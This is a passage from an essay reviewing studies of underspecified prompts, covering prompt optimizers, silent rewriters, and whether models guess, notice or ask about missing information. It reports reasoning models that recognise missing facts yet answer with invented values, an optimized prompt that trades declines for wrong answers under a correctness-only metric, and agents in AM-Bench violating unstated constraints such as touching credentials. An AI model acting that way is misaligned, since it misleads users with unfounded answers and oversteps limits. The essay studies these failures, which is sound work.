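The word problems are the clearest case. For example, a question might give the price of a loaf and ask for a baker's daily takings without saying how many loaves the baker sells. An optimizer can learn from other questions that the solver should show its working, but it can't learn the missing number from them, because that number is different in each question. MIPROv2 closed about 3% of the gap between the incomplete and complete questions, and GEPA closed almost none of it. The results were similar with Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, whose score rose from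 4.8% to 9.4% with MIPROv2 and 9.9% with GEPA.

The optimizers seem to have done much better on the mathematics questions, but much of that gain may be guessing. With the original prompts, the solver declined to answer 57.4% of these questions. After MIPROv2 it declined 4.9%, and after GEPA it declined none. Each question has four answer choices, so random guesses on the newly answered questions would add about 13 of the 21 points gained with MIPROv2 and 14 of the 18 gained with GEPA.

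Guessing doesn't work on the word problems, which have no options to choose from. On these, GEPA reduced the share of questions that the solver declined from 94.6% to 15.8%, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points. The optimized prompt is worse for the user, who now gets wrong answers to questions the solver used to decline. This happened because the metric rewarded only correct answers, so a wrong answer scored the same as a declined one.

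The solver got 87.7% of the medical cases right even without the missing details, so those questions must have still contained enough information to answer. How much an omission hurts depends on what is missing, and a word problem without one of its numbers is close to the worst case.

The simulated writer is harder to interpret. Its guideline for programming tasks calls for details such as whether a function changes its input and what it returns for an empty list. The guideline specifies the kinds of facts that matter, and the reference answer supplies them. Without the guideline, the writer reached only 8.9% on the word problems, even though it had the worked answer. It also needed guidance on which facts the solver would miss.

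Some of the success may come from answers leaking into the prompts. Richter and colleagues rejected prompts that copied too much of the reference answer or gave away the result, but they acknowledge that paraphrases could get through. They also had another model try to reconstruct the reference answer from the prompt, and it did about as well with the guided prompts as with the complete questions. They did not report this check for the programming tasks, where it would have been most interesting because the guided prompts beat the complete questions by more than 10 points. They attribute that gap to missing details in the benchmark's descriptions, but details leaked from the reference program would have the same effect.

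None of this affects the result for the optimizers, which never had the missing facts, or a second use of the guidelines, in which the researchers put one in the solver's instructions. The solver used it as a checklist and asked for whatever was missing. After ten turns, this had improved results by about 33 points on the programming tasks and 14 on the word problems. An optimizer can therefore identify what to ask, even when it can't infer the answer. But no real users took part, and they might give vague or mistaken answers.

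Richter and colleagues conclude that missing information has to come from the user. That is hard to dispute when the missing information is a number deleted from a word problem, and it is what we would expect from the data processing argument. But most requests are not like this, and many of the things people leave unsaid are much easier to guess.

### What solvers do without being told

The finding that solvers reliably met 41.1% of unstated requirements comes from an experiment with three jobs: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Yang and colleagues collected 20 requirements for each job, all considered important by at least one of three human annotators. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its job, so the researchers could compare how often solvers met the same requirement when it was stated and when it wasn't. Automatic checkers scored the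 outputs. Language models did much of this checking, and people agreed with them 95.6% of the time.

Solvers did especially well on format requirements, reliably meeting 70.7% of them without being told. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which solvers met it by 22.6 percentage points on average and by 93.1 points at worst.

A default can also change without warning. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on successive versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3. Most updates changed little or improved results. But the success rate fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For instance, when the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, GPT-4o's August version was 48% less likely to produce it than the May 2024 version.

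This matters most to a company that uses one prompt thousands of times and then changes models. The founder needs only one good letter and can read the draft to see whether it is skimmable. The models are old, so the exact percentages have probably changed, but each new model could also change the defaults.

The same study tested prompt optimizers on prompts that already stated 19 of the 20 requirements. The difficulty was that the solver, Llama-3.3-70B, couldn't keep track of so many at once. Solvers met 98.7% of requirements when each one was alone in a prompt, but Llama-3.3-70B met only 79.7% when 19 appeared together. The optimizers therefore mostly had to improve how the stated requirements were expressed, so this test is limited evidence about whether they can supply missing ones.

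| Method | Explaining code | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's one-pass rewriter | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Bayesian optimizer | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

OpenAI's rewriter, which had no outputs to work from, made the prompts two to four times as long, with an average gain of less than one point. COPRO, an optimizer from DSPy, tried several prompts and kept those whose outputs a language model scored highly for following the instructions. It improved results on two jobs but made them worse on the third.

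COPRO-R is the same optimizer with a better metric, the average success rate on all 20 requirements, whether or not the prompt states them. It gained 5.8 points on average, partly by grouping related requirements. The Bayesian optimizer searched for the best selection of requirements to state, without rewording them. It dropped about half and still gained 3.8 points, because the solver met many of the dropped requirements by default and had fewer instructions to follow.

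Perfectly recovering the one missing requirement could have added no more than five points to the average, since it is one of 20. Neither of the two successful methods had to recover it from the prompt, because COPRO-R's metric already tested for it and the Bayesian optimizer chose from the full list. People had written down everything that mattered before the optimization began, which the founder hasn't done.

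Rewording can make a prompt worse when the original wording is good. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* tested one-pass rewriting of search queries. Ranking quality fell by 9.0% on a set of financial questions, rose by 5.1% on questions about COVID-19 research, and didn't change on a set of scientific claims. The improvement rests on only 50 queries and is statistically uncertain. Rankings tended to get worse when the rewriter replaced specialist terms that already matched the documents. A founder who writes "ARR" (annual recurring revenue) in a prompt may likewise get a better result if the rewriter keeps the term.

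### A picture the rewriter could not see

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports an older experiment, run in December 2023, that is unusual because it gave real people a goal the researchers could check. The researchers showed each participant one of 15 pictures and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible with an image generator. The analysis covered 1,893 people, who each had to make at least ten attempts. They were paid $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best image was in the top fifth.

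The experiment randomly assigned each participant one of three systems. The first was DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI image model. The second was DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the participant's prompt unchanged. The third was DALL-E 3 as it normally worked at the time, when GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt. Software then measured how similar each image was to the target.

Without the rewriting, DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. With the rewriting, it beat DALL-E 2 by only 0.0069. Silent rewriting therefore removed 58% of the newer model's advantage (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). The true loss may be greater, because the hidden instruction reduced but didn't eliminate the rewriting in the second group.

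The participant could see the target and GPT-4 couldn't, but this missing information explains only part of the problem. Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. Its job was to improve images in general, for example by adding detail, whereas the participants had to match one particular image. A rewriter told to change nothing of substance would have avoided much of this damage, but it still couldn't have added the colour of a wall that the participant had forgotten to mention.

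The rewriting may also have made it harder for people to learn. When Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, they got about half of the improvement. The other half came from people adapting to the better model, for instance by writing prompts that were 24% longer. Adapting by trial and error is harder when a rewriter invisibly changes people's prompts, although the experiment did not test this explanation separately.

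Newer image rewriters often have more suitable instructions. The rewriter in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) must preserve every requirement in the prompt and "not invent a preference" where the user has left a choice open. The evaluation compares the image with the original prompt, so unwanted additions can count against the rewriter. This deals with the mismatch of goals that spoiled the 2023 results. But a score based on the original prompt can't measure whether the image meets preferences the user didn't write down.

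Rewriting can also help a generator interpret what the prompt already implies. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) examines over-realization, a failure in which a generator draws something the prompt mentions but that shouldn't appear in the picture, such as the literal image in a figure of speech. The study tested five image generators with two commercial-grade rewriters, one from the makers of Qwen-Image and one from Ideogram, on several types of prompt.

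For prompts about things that don't exist, thoughts in someone's mind, or figures of speech, rewriting reduced the failure rate in 29 of 30 comparisons. Ideogram's rewriter lowered it to 11% or less for prompts about things that don't exist. But on prompts that depend on a point of view, the Qwen rewriter made all five generators worse, with failure rates of 84% to 91%. A careful human reader could have understood all of these prompts without knowing more about the user, so the failures come from misreading the prompts.

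*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an image system with a built-in rewriter, reports that the quality of rewriting also depended heavily on the instructions the rewriter received, and that different generators need different rewriters. This is one reason not to treat the 58% loss from 2023 as a permanent property of rewriting.

None of these newer tests measures whether the picture matches what a particular user had in mind. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It points out that automatic optimizers assume the first prompt already reflects what the user wants. Its system instead has the user choose between pictures and builds the prompt from those choices. In a study, 128 people working on their own ideas rated the results as 19.8% closer to their intentions than those from prompts they wrote by hand. The study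 didn't compare the system with a silent rewriter, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the extra information and how much from better wording.

### Teaching people to say what they want

If the user has the missing information, another option is to make the user better at providing it. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared this directly with automatic rewriting. The 30 participants had little experience of prompting. They were given a finished game to play or sample conversations with a finished chatbot, and asked to write a prompt that would reproduce the game or chatbot. The score was the average of the percentage of the program's requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage that the solver's output met.

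Half of the participants then spent 40 minutes practising how to state requirements. A tutoring program pointed out what they had missed, and sometimes showed them what a game would look like if a programmer followed their vague instructions literally. For example, if someone wrote that the keys should move the pieces in Tetris, the pieces might also move upward. The other half watched an ordinary tutorial on prompting and practised with ChatGPT. Everyone then took a second test with different programs.

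The group that practised writing requirements improved by 19 points, from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the tutorial group improved by 0.7 points. Ma and colleagues then ran the tutorial group's prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular rewriter from ChatGPT's add-on store, which raised the group's total gain to 7.3 points. Rewriting helped, but it didn't make up for what people had left out of their prompts.

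Although the participants had the finished program in front of them, they scored low at the start and left out most of what defined it. Richter and colleagues' simulated writer had the same trouble when it had the answers but no guideline. Users can therefore have all the information and still not pass it on, which supports both the complaint that writing prompts is hard and the view that someone has to supply the facts.

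Across all the prompts, the rewriter reduced the average number of missing requirements from 4.4 to 3.9. For example, it would add the requirement to display a message announcing a tied game, which the solver didn't do without being told. That requirement is easy to guess, since any such game can end in a tie. But the rewriter never added the instruction to cross out the winning cells to any of the 51 prompts that lacked it. The game doesn't require this, and someone who hadn't seen this version would have no reason to think of it.

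The rewriter also introduced mistakes. Five participants asked for a list labelled A, B, C, and it changed four of these requests to ask for numbered lists. When two others asked for an "interactive" game, it changed the request to one for a web application, which was much harder for the solver to get right.

The experiment was a hard test for rewriters for two reasons. First, Prompt Maker is a simple tool that rephrases a prompt without checking whether the new version works, and a better rewriter would probably have avoided the lettering mistake. Second, the programs were deliberately unusual. Ma and colleagues took the games from an introductory programming course, whose instructors had added odd features so that students couldn't easily cheat with language models. They also added unusual requirements to the chatbots. The figure of zero out of 51 therefore doesn't show how often a rewriter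 would miss something in an everyday request.

The experiment also doesn't prove that training would help people with their own tasks, because participants had to describe a program that already existed, whereas the founder has to decide what the letter should contain. Even after training, participants' statements of the requirements scored only 41%, so teaching everyone to write complete prompts is not a full solution either.

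### How much rewriting recovers

The results differ so much because the experiments differed in how much of the missing information was available or could be guessed. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues used, the simulated user had mentioned every detail by the end, and rewriting recovered about 55% of the performance that GPT-5.2 had lost. The participants in the study by Ma and colleagues left out many details, some of them easy to guess, and Prompt Maker restored about 11% of the missing requirements. In the word problems, where the numbers were missing and could not be guessed, the better of the two optimizers recovered about 3%. These percentages measure different things, so only the general pattern means much.

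Even when the conversation contains the facts, a rewriter has to do more than collect them. With GPT-4o-mini as the solver, Liu and colleagues found that a summary of the conversation raised the score only from 53.6 to 54.7, and a memory tool that stored facts about the user raised it to 56.5. Their own rewriter raised it to 73.9. It followed rules that another model had written by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests.

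The studies' designs also favour opposite results. Those in which rewriting failed badly withheld information that was almost impossible to guess, either by deleting numbers or by choosing games with odd features. In the most favourable study, by Sarkar and colleagues, the judges didn't know what the original users wanted, so they couldn't count a plausible wrong guess as a failure. Ordinary requests probably fall in between, with many unstated requirements that can be guessed, like the message about a tied game, and a few that almost certainly can't, like the crossed-out cells.

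None of these studies measured that mixture directly. To do so, researchers would have to ask people to bring their own tasks and write down beforehand everything they could think of that mattered. The same solver would then answer both the original prompt and a silent rewrite, and each person would compare the two results without knowing which was which. Jahani and colleagues came closest, because they gave real people a definite goal, but they chose that goal themselves, and it was a picture anyone could check the results against. A founder writing a letter to investors has no such target and may discover some of what they want only by reading the two drafts.

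## Whether more capable models close the gap

Most of the models in those experiments are now old, and the founder can use much better ones. This raises the question of whether the problem will go away as models improve.

Kaleta, writing on a personal website, argues that more capable models won't close the gap, because unstated intent remains the reason prompts fail even as models' reasoning and access to context improve. Part of this argument is about proportions. If reasoning errors decline faster than wrong guesses about the user, a growing share of the remaining failures will come from things the user left out. But those failures could be getting rarer too, so Kaleta could be right about the share even as users encounter fewer failures overall.

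The opposing view is that better models will infer intent well enough for most purposes. Some of the best evidence for it comes from agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a file system or a web browser. Anthropic tracked how its own staff used Claude Code, its programming agent, and The Greek Courier reprinted the figures in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Some of that fall may reflect growing trust, or staff who had learned to write better instructions, but staff still got more of what they wanted while intervening less.

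Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a larger study of the same product, covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work. Sessions by apparent novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or better. One sign of skill was how precisely users framed their directions. The study can't show that people needed to make all those planning decisions, since some may have just preferred to, but its results suggest that specifying the work well still helps.

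The two sides may also mean different things by "intelligence", which covers three abilities that need not improve together: guessing what most users in this position would want, noticing that the prompt leaves out something important, and asking about the gap or otherwise raising it with the user before acting on a guess. A model with a good sense of investor letters might guess that revenue should come near the top, notice that the prompt does not address the lost customer, and still write the whole letter without asking.

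### Guessing

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, measured how smoothly a model gets to what a particular user meant. They started with ambiguous requests whose possible readings were already known. For example, a request about senior employees could refer to age, rank or date of joining. For each reading, they listed the fewest preferences needed to single it out and gave the list to a simulated user.

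The model could then answer or ask a question, for up to ten turns. If its answer rested on a wrong assumption, the simulated user corrected that assumption. The user answered questions about anything on the list and responded to any other question by telling the model to use its best judgment. Nobody told the models that the requests were ambiguous. The clean interaction rate is the percentage of conversations with no wrong assumption, no repeated question and no irrelevant question.

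| Clean interaction rate (%) | General knowledge (AmbigQA) | Database queries (Ambrosia) | Charts (nvBench 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 34.8 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 23.4 | 36.3 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.5 | 37.6 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.8 | 36.0 | 19.9 |
| Rough ceiling for a model that never asks | 31.3 | 42.4 | 33.2 |

GPT-5.4 is far more capable than Phi-4, a small Microsoft model from 2024. GPT-5.4's rate was about ten points higher on general knowledge, but their rates were nearly equal on database queries, even though GPT-5.4 eventually got 66.2% of those queries right and Phi-4 only 44.6%. GPT-5.4 was much better at writing the query after the user had corrected it, but hardly better at working out initially what the user meant.

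The bottom row of the table is a calculation from the sizes of the benchmarks, not one of the paper's results. Dutta and colleagues ran each request once for every reading, which turned 1,142 general-knowledge questions into 3,649 conversations. A model that answers at once has to commit to a reading without knowing which user it has. On average it can match at most 1,142 of the 3,649 users, or 31.3%. (The ceiling is rough because one answer can sometimes satisfy two readings, and because the models did ask the occasional question.)

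Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are already at about that level on general knowledge, so a more intelligent model that still answered immediately could hardly improve on them. The data processing argument implies this ceiling on guessing, and the models seem to have reached it in a real test. The chart requests leave more room for improvement. Models often guessed which column belonged on which axis, and a better model might infer more from the table.

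The ceiling would be higher with real users, because the test gives every reading equal weight, while people mean some readings more often than others. One common mistake in the test was to assume the best-known meaning, such as the American version of something instead of the British one. That assumption would be sensible in a product with mostly American users. Guessing has probably improved more on ordinary requests than these figures indicate.

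### Noticing

A model can only point out a gap it has noticed. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, asked ten models to judge whether each of 1,000 general-knowledge questions was ambiguous. Human annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous, and most of the models identified between 60% and 80% of those.

That sounds fairly good, but most of the models did noticeably worse on the clear questions, which they often labelled ambiguous, so part of their success came from a readiness to say "ambiguous". GPT-4 had the opposite bias and was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are less interesting now than the kinds of ambiguity the models noticed.

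People often explained that a question lacked scope. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent, a front or a single battle. The models' explanations mentioned missing scope much less often, and more often mentioned that several people or things shared a name. This fits the earlier distinction between ambiguity, which is visible in the words, and underspecification.

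Leaving scope out of a query hurts the results. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents similar to ChatGPT's Deep Research. To see what people leave out, they collected 176 pairs of queries from three junior researchers, each with a first attempt and the fuller version the researcher later settled on. The first attempt lacked scope in 45% of the pairs, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. The team then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks, for example by changing "non-aspirin NSAIDs" to "pain relievers".

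Three agents answered the complete and the reduced queries, and a language model scored every report against the complete query. Removing scope or terminology lowered the scores substantially, and the drop was statistically significant for most agents and benchmarks. But the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before. The agents wrote sound reports on a broader or slightly different question. This kind of failure is harder to catch than an invented fact because checking every footnote would not reveal it.

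When the query was incomplete, the agents took their search terms less from the user's words and more from the model's own knowledge. They also found more documents they had not seen before, but made no more use of what they found when writing their next searches. They could not learn from further searching which question the user had in mind.

Removing preferences hurt less, and the effect was often not significant. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models cannot guess personal preferences, because "preferences" here mostly meant formats, comparisons and criteria for the answer. The scoring also largely rewarded coverage of the subject, and nobody asked users whether the reports suited them. Only 150 queries had preferences to remove, against 477 with scope, so a real effect would be harder to detect. The result does show that a research agent can produce a reasonable report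 without knowing whether the reader wanted a table, but has much more trouble if it doesn't know which decade or population the reader meant.

All three agents usually answered with no sign that they had noticed missing information. One ran on GPT-5.4, and the other two ran on smaller models trained for deep research. The specialized models did better than GPT-5.4 on complete queries, but their performance dropped more when queries were incomplete, so the models that were better at the task depended more on a good query.

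### When every attempt agrees

Stoica and colleagues proposed running the solver several times and looking for disagreement, rather than relying on a model to notice a gap. This assumes that outputs will differ if the prompt allows several readings. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this assumption on programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B.

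One task asks for a function that returns the largest value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, whether whole or decimal. The hidden tests show that the task's creator wanted the largest whole number. A user who saw ten programs give the same kind of answer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Richter and Papadakis call this detrimental semantic collapse. A model has collapsed on a task if all its programs behave identically on the test inputs, and the collapse is detrimental if those programs are all wrong. With ten programs per task, this happened on 10% to 11% of the tasks in MBPP, a set of simple Python problems. When the task descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, it happened on 23% to 55%, depending on the model and the type of defect. Average disagreement among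 the programs did rise, as one would hope, but on a large group of tasks there was still none.

More attempts help slowly. If a model would produce a particular reading with probability *ε*, the chance that *k* independent attempts all miss it is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

If a model produces a reading 1% of the time, ten attempts will miss it about 90% of the time, and it takes about 300 attempts to reduce that to 5%. Richter and Papadakis estimate that making that many attempts at each of the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, compared with about $13 for ten attempts each. More attempts also can't reveal a reading the model would never produce. Comparing different models may be a better check, since *CLAIM* (2026) reports that their answers often diverge when a query is ambiguous, but models that learned the same defaults could miss the same readings.

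The researchers also simulated a system that asks the user a question whenever its programs give different results. With GPT-4.1-mini on the ambiguous tasks, the success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% the model reached with the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking a question. Even when it did ask, the question sometimes didn't address the misunderstanding, because two programs based on the same misunderstanding might differ only in how they handled an empty list.

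Defective descriptions did much less damage on the other two benchmarks, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. Examples can show a requirement that the written instructions leave out, as the founder's old letters might.

### Asking

When asked ambiguous questions in the ordinary way, the models that Su and Cardie tested nearly always answered without asking for clarification, even if they could recognize the ambiguity. The Claude models asked most often, on at most 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more accurate but even less likely to ask, so a founder who connects an assistant to the company's files may get a better-informed letter and fewer questions about what the files don't cover.

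Training models to reason can make matters worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that nobody could answer definitively as written. One example asks how much medicine to give a dog, and includes the prescription in milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A model passed if it abstained, which could mean asking for the weight, expressing uncertainty or saying it didn't know.

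Larger models were barely better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, though they were more accurate on answerable questions. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate still, but its abstention either didn't improve or got worse. The models often mentioned the uncertainty in their reasoning, then gave a final answer with an invented weight or its equivalent.

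Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training reward is responsible. Reasoning training usually rewards correct answers to questions that have one, so a model gains nothing from learning when not to answer. The metric GEPA used on the incomplete word problems had the same flaw.

The models in *AbstentionBench* are from 2024 and early 2025, but a more recent study shows the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models abstained less reliably than people or versions of the same models without reasoning training, even after a prompt warned them that information might be missing. They typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then continued anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that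 reasoning models internally detected that a problem had no solution but didn't report it in their answers. These models were fairly small (the largest in Tsvilodub's comparison had 32 billion parameters), so the results may not apply to the leading ones.

The same study also found that a different reward, which penalized reasoning past the point where the model had settled whether anything was missing, improved abstention by 14.7% on average without hurting the answers to complete questions. This improvement didn't require a bigger model, which suggests that models fail to point out missing information largely because of how they are trained. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports similar progress in training models to choose useful questions.

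Instructions alone are less precise. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity. On general-knowledge questions, wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, the average conversation more than doubled in length, and the clean interaction rate fell from 31.8% to 24.6%. That rate fell by more than half on database queries and rose only on chart requests, from 19.9% to 29.6%.

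Results improved when a coding assistant read 600 conversations, along with a record of what had gone wrong in each, and wrote more careful instructions about when to ask. GPT-5.4's clean interaction rate then rose to 39.5% on general knowledge, 44.8% on database queries and 32.0% on charts. The first two are above the rough ceiling for a model that never asks. This is a success for prompt rewriting, though the facts about each user still came from that user's replies.

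The usual compromise between asking and guessing is to state an assumption and carry on, as OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 suggests. But when Wen and colleagues tested research agents, they found that under three of the four kinds of omission, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports in which the agent hadn't noticed the omission. This doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful. The researchers point out that agents may have done so mainly for the worst gaps, where any guess was likely to fail. A stated assumption at least lets the founder spot the error, but it helps much less on page 12 of a finished report than before the work begins.

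### Rules that nobody stated

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in this literature: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3 and two DeepSeek V4 models. Each model ran in four harnesses. A harness is the software around an agent that controls what the model sees and runs its tools. The benchmark has 48 practical tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or transcribing audio, with one complete version and six incomplete versions of each. Each model attempted every version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

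The incomplete versions left one of three things ambiguous or missing: the goal, the inputs (such as which data source to trust), or the constraints on the agent's actions. Completion means the agent did the work, compliance means it kept to the constraints in the complete version, and success requires both.

| Unclear part of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
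| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Inputs, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Inputs, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent usually fails to finish without a clear goal, which alerts the user to a problem, but it finishes almost as often as usual without clear constraints. Averaged over the two constraint rows, completion fell by 2.1 points while compliance fell by 73.0. Suppose the founder's lost customer had left under a confidentiality agreement that appears nowhere in the company's files. The assistant could write an excellent letter that looks complete but names the customer.

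The zero in the bottom row needs careful interpretation because the test's designers judged agents by rules nobody had given them and supplied tempting tools that broke those rules. Some violations involved protected profiles or credentials, which a cautious employee might have left alone without being told. Others must have been impossible to foresee. The test doesn't separate the two kinds, so it can't show how many violations better judgment would have prevented.

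The agents also seldom asked about constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated how much success would rise if every question led to full information, by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's results on the complete task. The estimated gain was about 15 points for unclear goals, 8 for unclear inputs and only 3 for unclear constraints. Agents ask about a missing goal because it obstructs their work, but they can carry on working when a constraint is missing.

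How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. Agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs with the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The standard deviation across the five models was about half that across the four harnesses. A company that wants its assistant to ask more may get more questions by changing the harness than by waiting for the next model.

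The two GPT-5.6 models came first and second when the tasks were complete, and last and second to last on average when they weren't. An agent that stopped to ask a question got no reply and so usually failed, but the order of the models stayed the same after Huang and colleagues gave them credit for their questions. The lead on complete instructions didn't carry over to incomplete ones. This doesn't show that stronger models are worse with vague requests in general, because the result comes from one benchmark with a five-minute limit, and Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to help draft the incomplete versions.

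### What the newest models might change

None of these experiments tested GPT-6.2. The evidence that models notice gaps and ignore them comes mostly from older or smaller models. It is also the evidence most likely to go out of date, because developers now know about the problem and have rewards that reduce it. Claude Code already stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

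The change has been uneven, however. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) told models to place particular pieces, some of which were easy to confuse. GPT-5.5 and the much older GPT-4.1 both asked questions so rarely that the researchers couldn't tell whether they were asking about the right things. The models did at least ask more when their own estimates were less certain.

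Of the three abilities, guessing is the most clearly linked to capability. A model that knows more about investor letters will choose better defaults, and its guesses should keep improving wherever the prompt or the files contain clues that current models miss. Noticing probably improves too, at least for gaps that someone with wide experience would spot, though *AbstentionBench* is a reason not to assume this. Asking seems to depend mainly on what developers reward and how they build the software around the model, so they could fix much of it without a more intelligent model, and greater intelligence alone might not fix it.

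A more capable model still can't reliably guess facts that are missing from its inputs. If two founders provide the same prompt and files but only one has signed a confidentiality agreement, even the most capable model can't tell which one. It could, however, recognize that departing customers sometimes insist on such agreements, and ask each founder whether they have signed one.

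## Contradictory and unsettled preferences

The founder knows whether they have signed a confidentiality agreement, so one question can settle it. But the founder may also want two incompatible things, or may not have decided what they want. In those cases there is no complete preference for a rewriter to find, however much information it has about the founder.

### Twelve projects in 100 words

Suppose the company has twelve projects, and the founder asks for an update of at most 100 words that gives each project at least 20. Twelve times 20 is 240, so no such update can exist. A rewriter can work this out without help. It can also list the main ways out, because any two of the three requirements are compatible:

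- Keep the word limit and the 20 words per project, and cover only five projects.
- Keep the word limit and all twelve projects, and give each project about eight words.
- Keep all twelve projects and the 20 words each, and let the update run to 240 words.

There are compromises in between, such as 160 words on eight projects. Each of these repairs drops or loosens something the founder asked for, and the rewriter can't work out by arithmetic which loss the founder would mind least. The same prompt could come from founders with different priorities. If the investors read their updates on their phones, the founder might cut seven projects (and would then have to choose which seven). If each investor had backed a different project, the founder would probably want to mention all twelve.

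A rewriter that turns this request into a consistent prompt resolves the conflict for the user, whether or not it reports doing so. If the new prompt specifies 100 words on the five most important projects, the solver has no way to detect the conflict. A founder who never sees that prompt gets an update that reads well but omits seven projects. Passing on the original prompt might have been better, since the solver could at least have flagged the problem.

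Many contradictions are only loose wording, though, and a good reader can resolve them. "All twelve projects are on schedule except the payments system" covers every project in ten words, and a founder who would be happy with that sentence never needed 20 words on each. Someone who asks an assistant for a thorough but brief report usually wants the important points and no padding. In such cases the person has a coherent preference, and better models should find it more reliably.

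The contradiction is real if the founder still wants all three things after seeing the arithmetic. Even then, the founder may immediately say, "Oh, leave out the small ones." That founder already had a priority but hadn't mentioned it, so the rewriter was missing a fact about the user. Another founder might look at the three options and not know which to choose. That founder has no priority yet, so the rewriter can't find one by predicting more accurately.

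### Weights and priorities

The founder could settle the conflict in advance by saying how bad each kind of loss would be. One way is to give each possible update a penalty and choose the update with the lowest one:

$$\text{penalty} = a \times (\text{words over } 100) + b \times (\text{projects left out}) + c \times (\text{words missing})$$

The number of missing words is the total shortfall across all projects in the update that get fewer than 20 words each. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* express how much the founder minds each loss. The table gives the penalties for the three repairs under three sets of weights.

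| Weights | Twelve projects, 240 words | Five projects, 100 words | Twelve projects, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 10, *c* = 1 | 140 | **70** | 140 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 50, *c* = 0.5 | 140 | 350 | **70** |
| *a* = 0.2, *b* = 10, *c* = 1 | **28** | 70 | 140 |

Different weights lead to different updates. Once someone has fixed the weights, any competent model can calculate the update. But the weights can't be inferred from the founder's request, and a rewriter that fills in plausible numbers is still choosing for the founder.

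Few people could state such weights. It is easier to give a ranking, such as the word limit first, then covering every project, then detail. Under that ranking, the 100-word update on all twelve projects is the best choice. But rankings are crude. A founder who followed this one strictly would give up any amount of detail to avoid going one word over the limit. The founder could also pick one of the three updates. Picking the one with five projects would show that the founder minds leaving out a project less than adding 20 words, which is useful for the next letter too.

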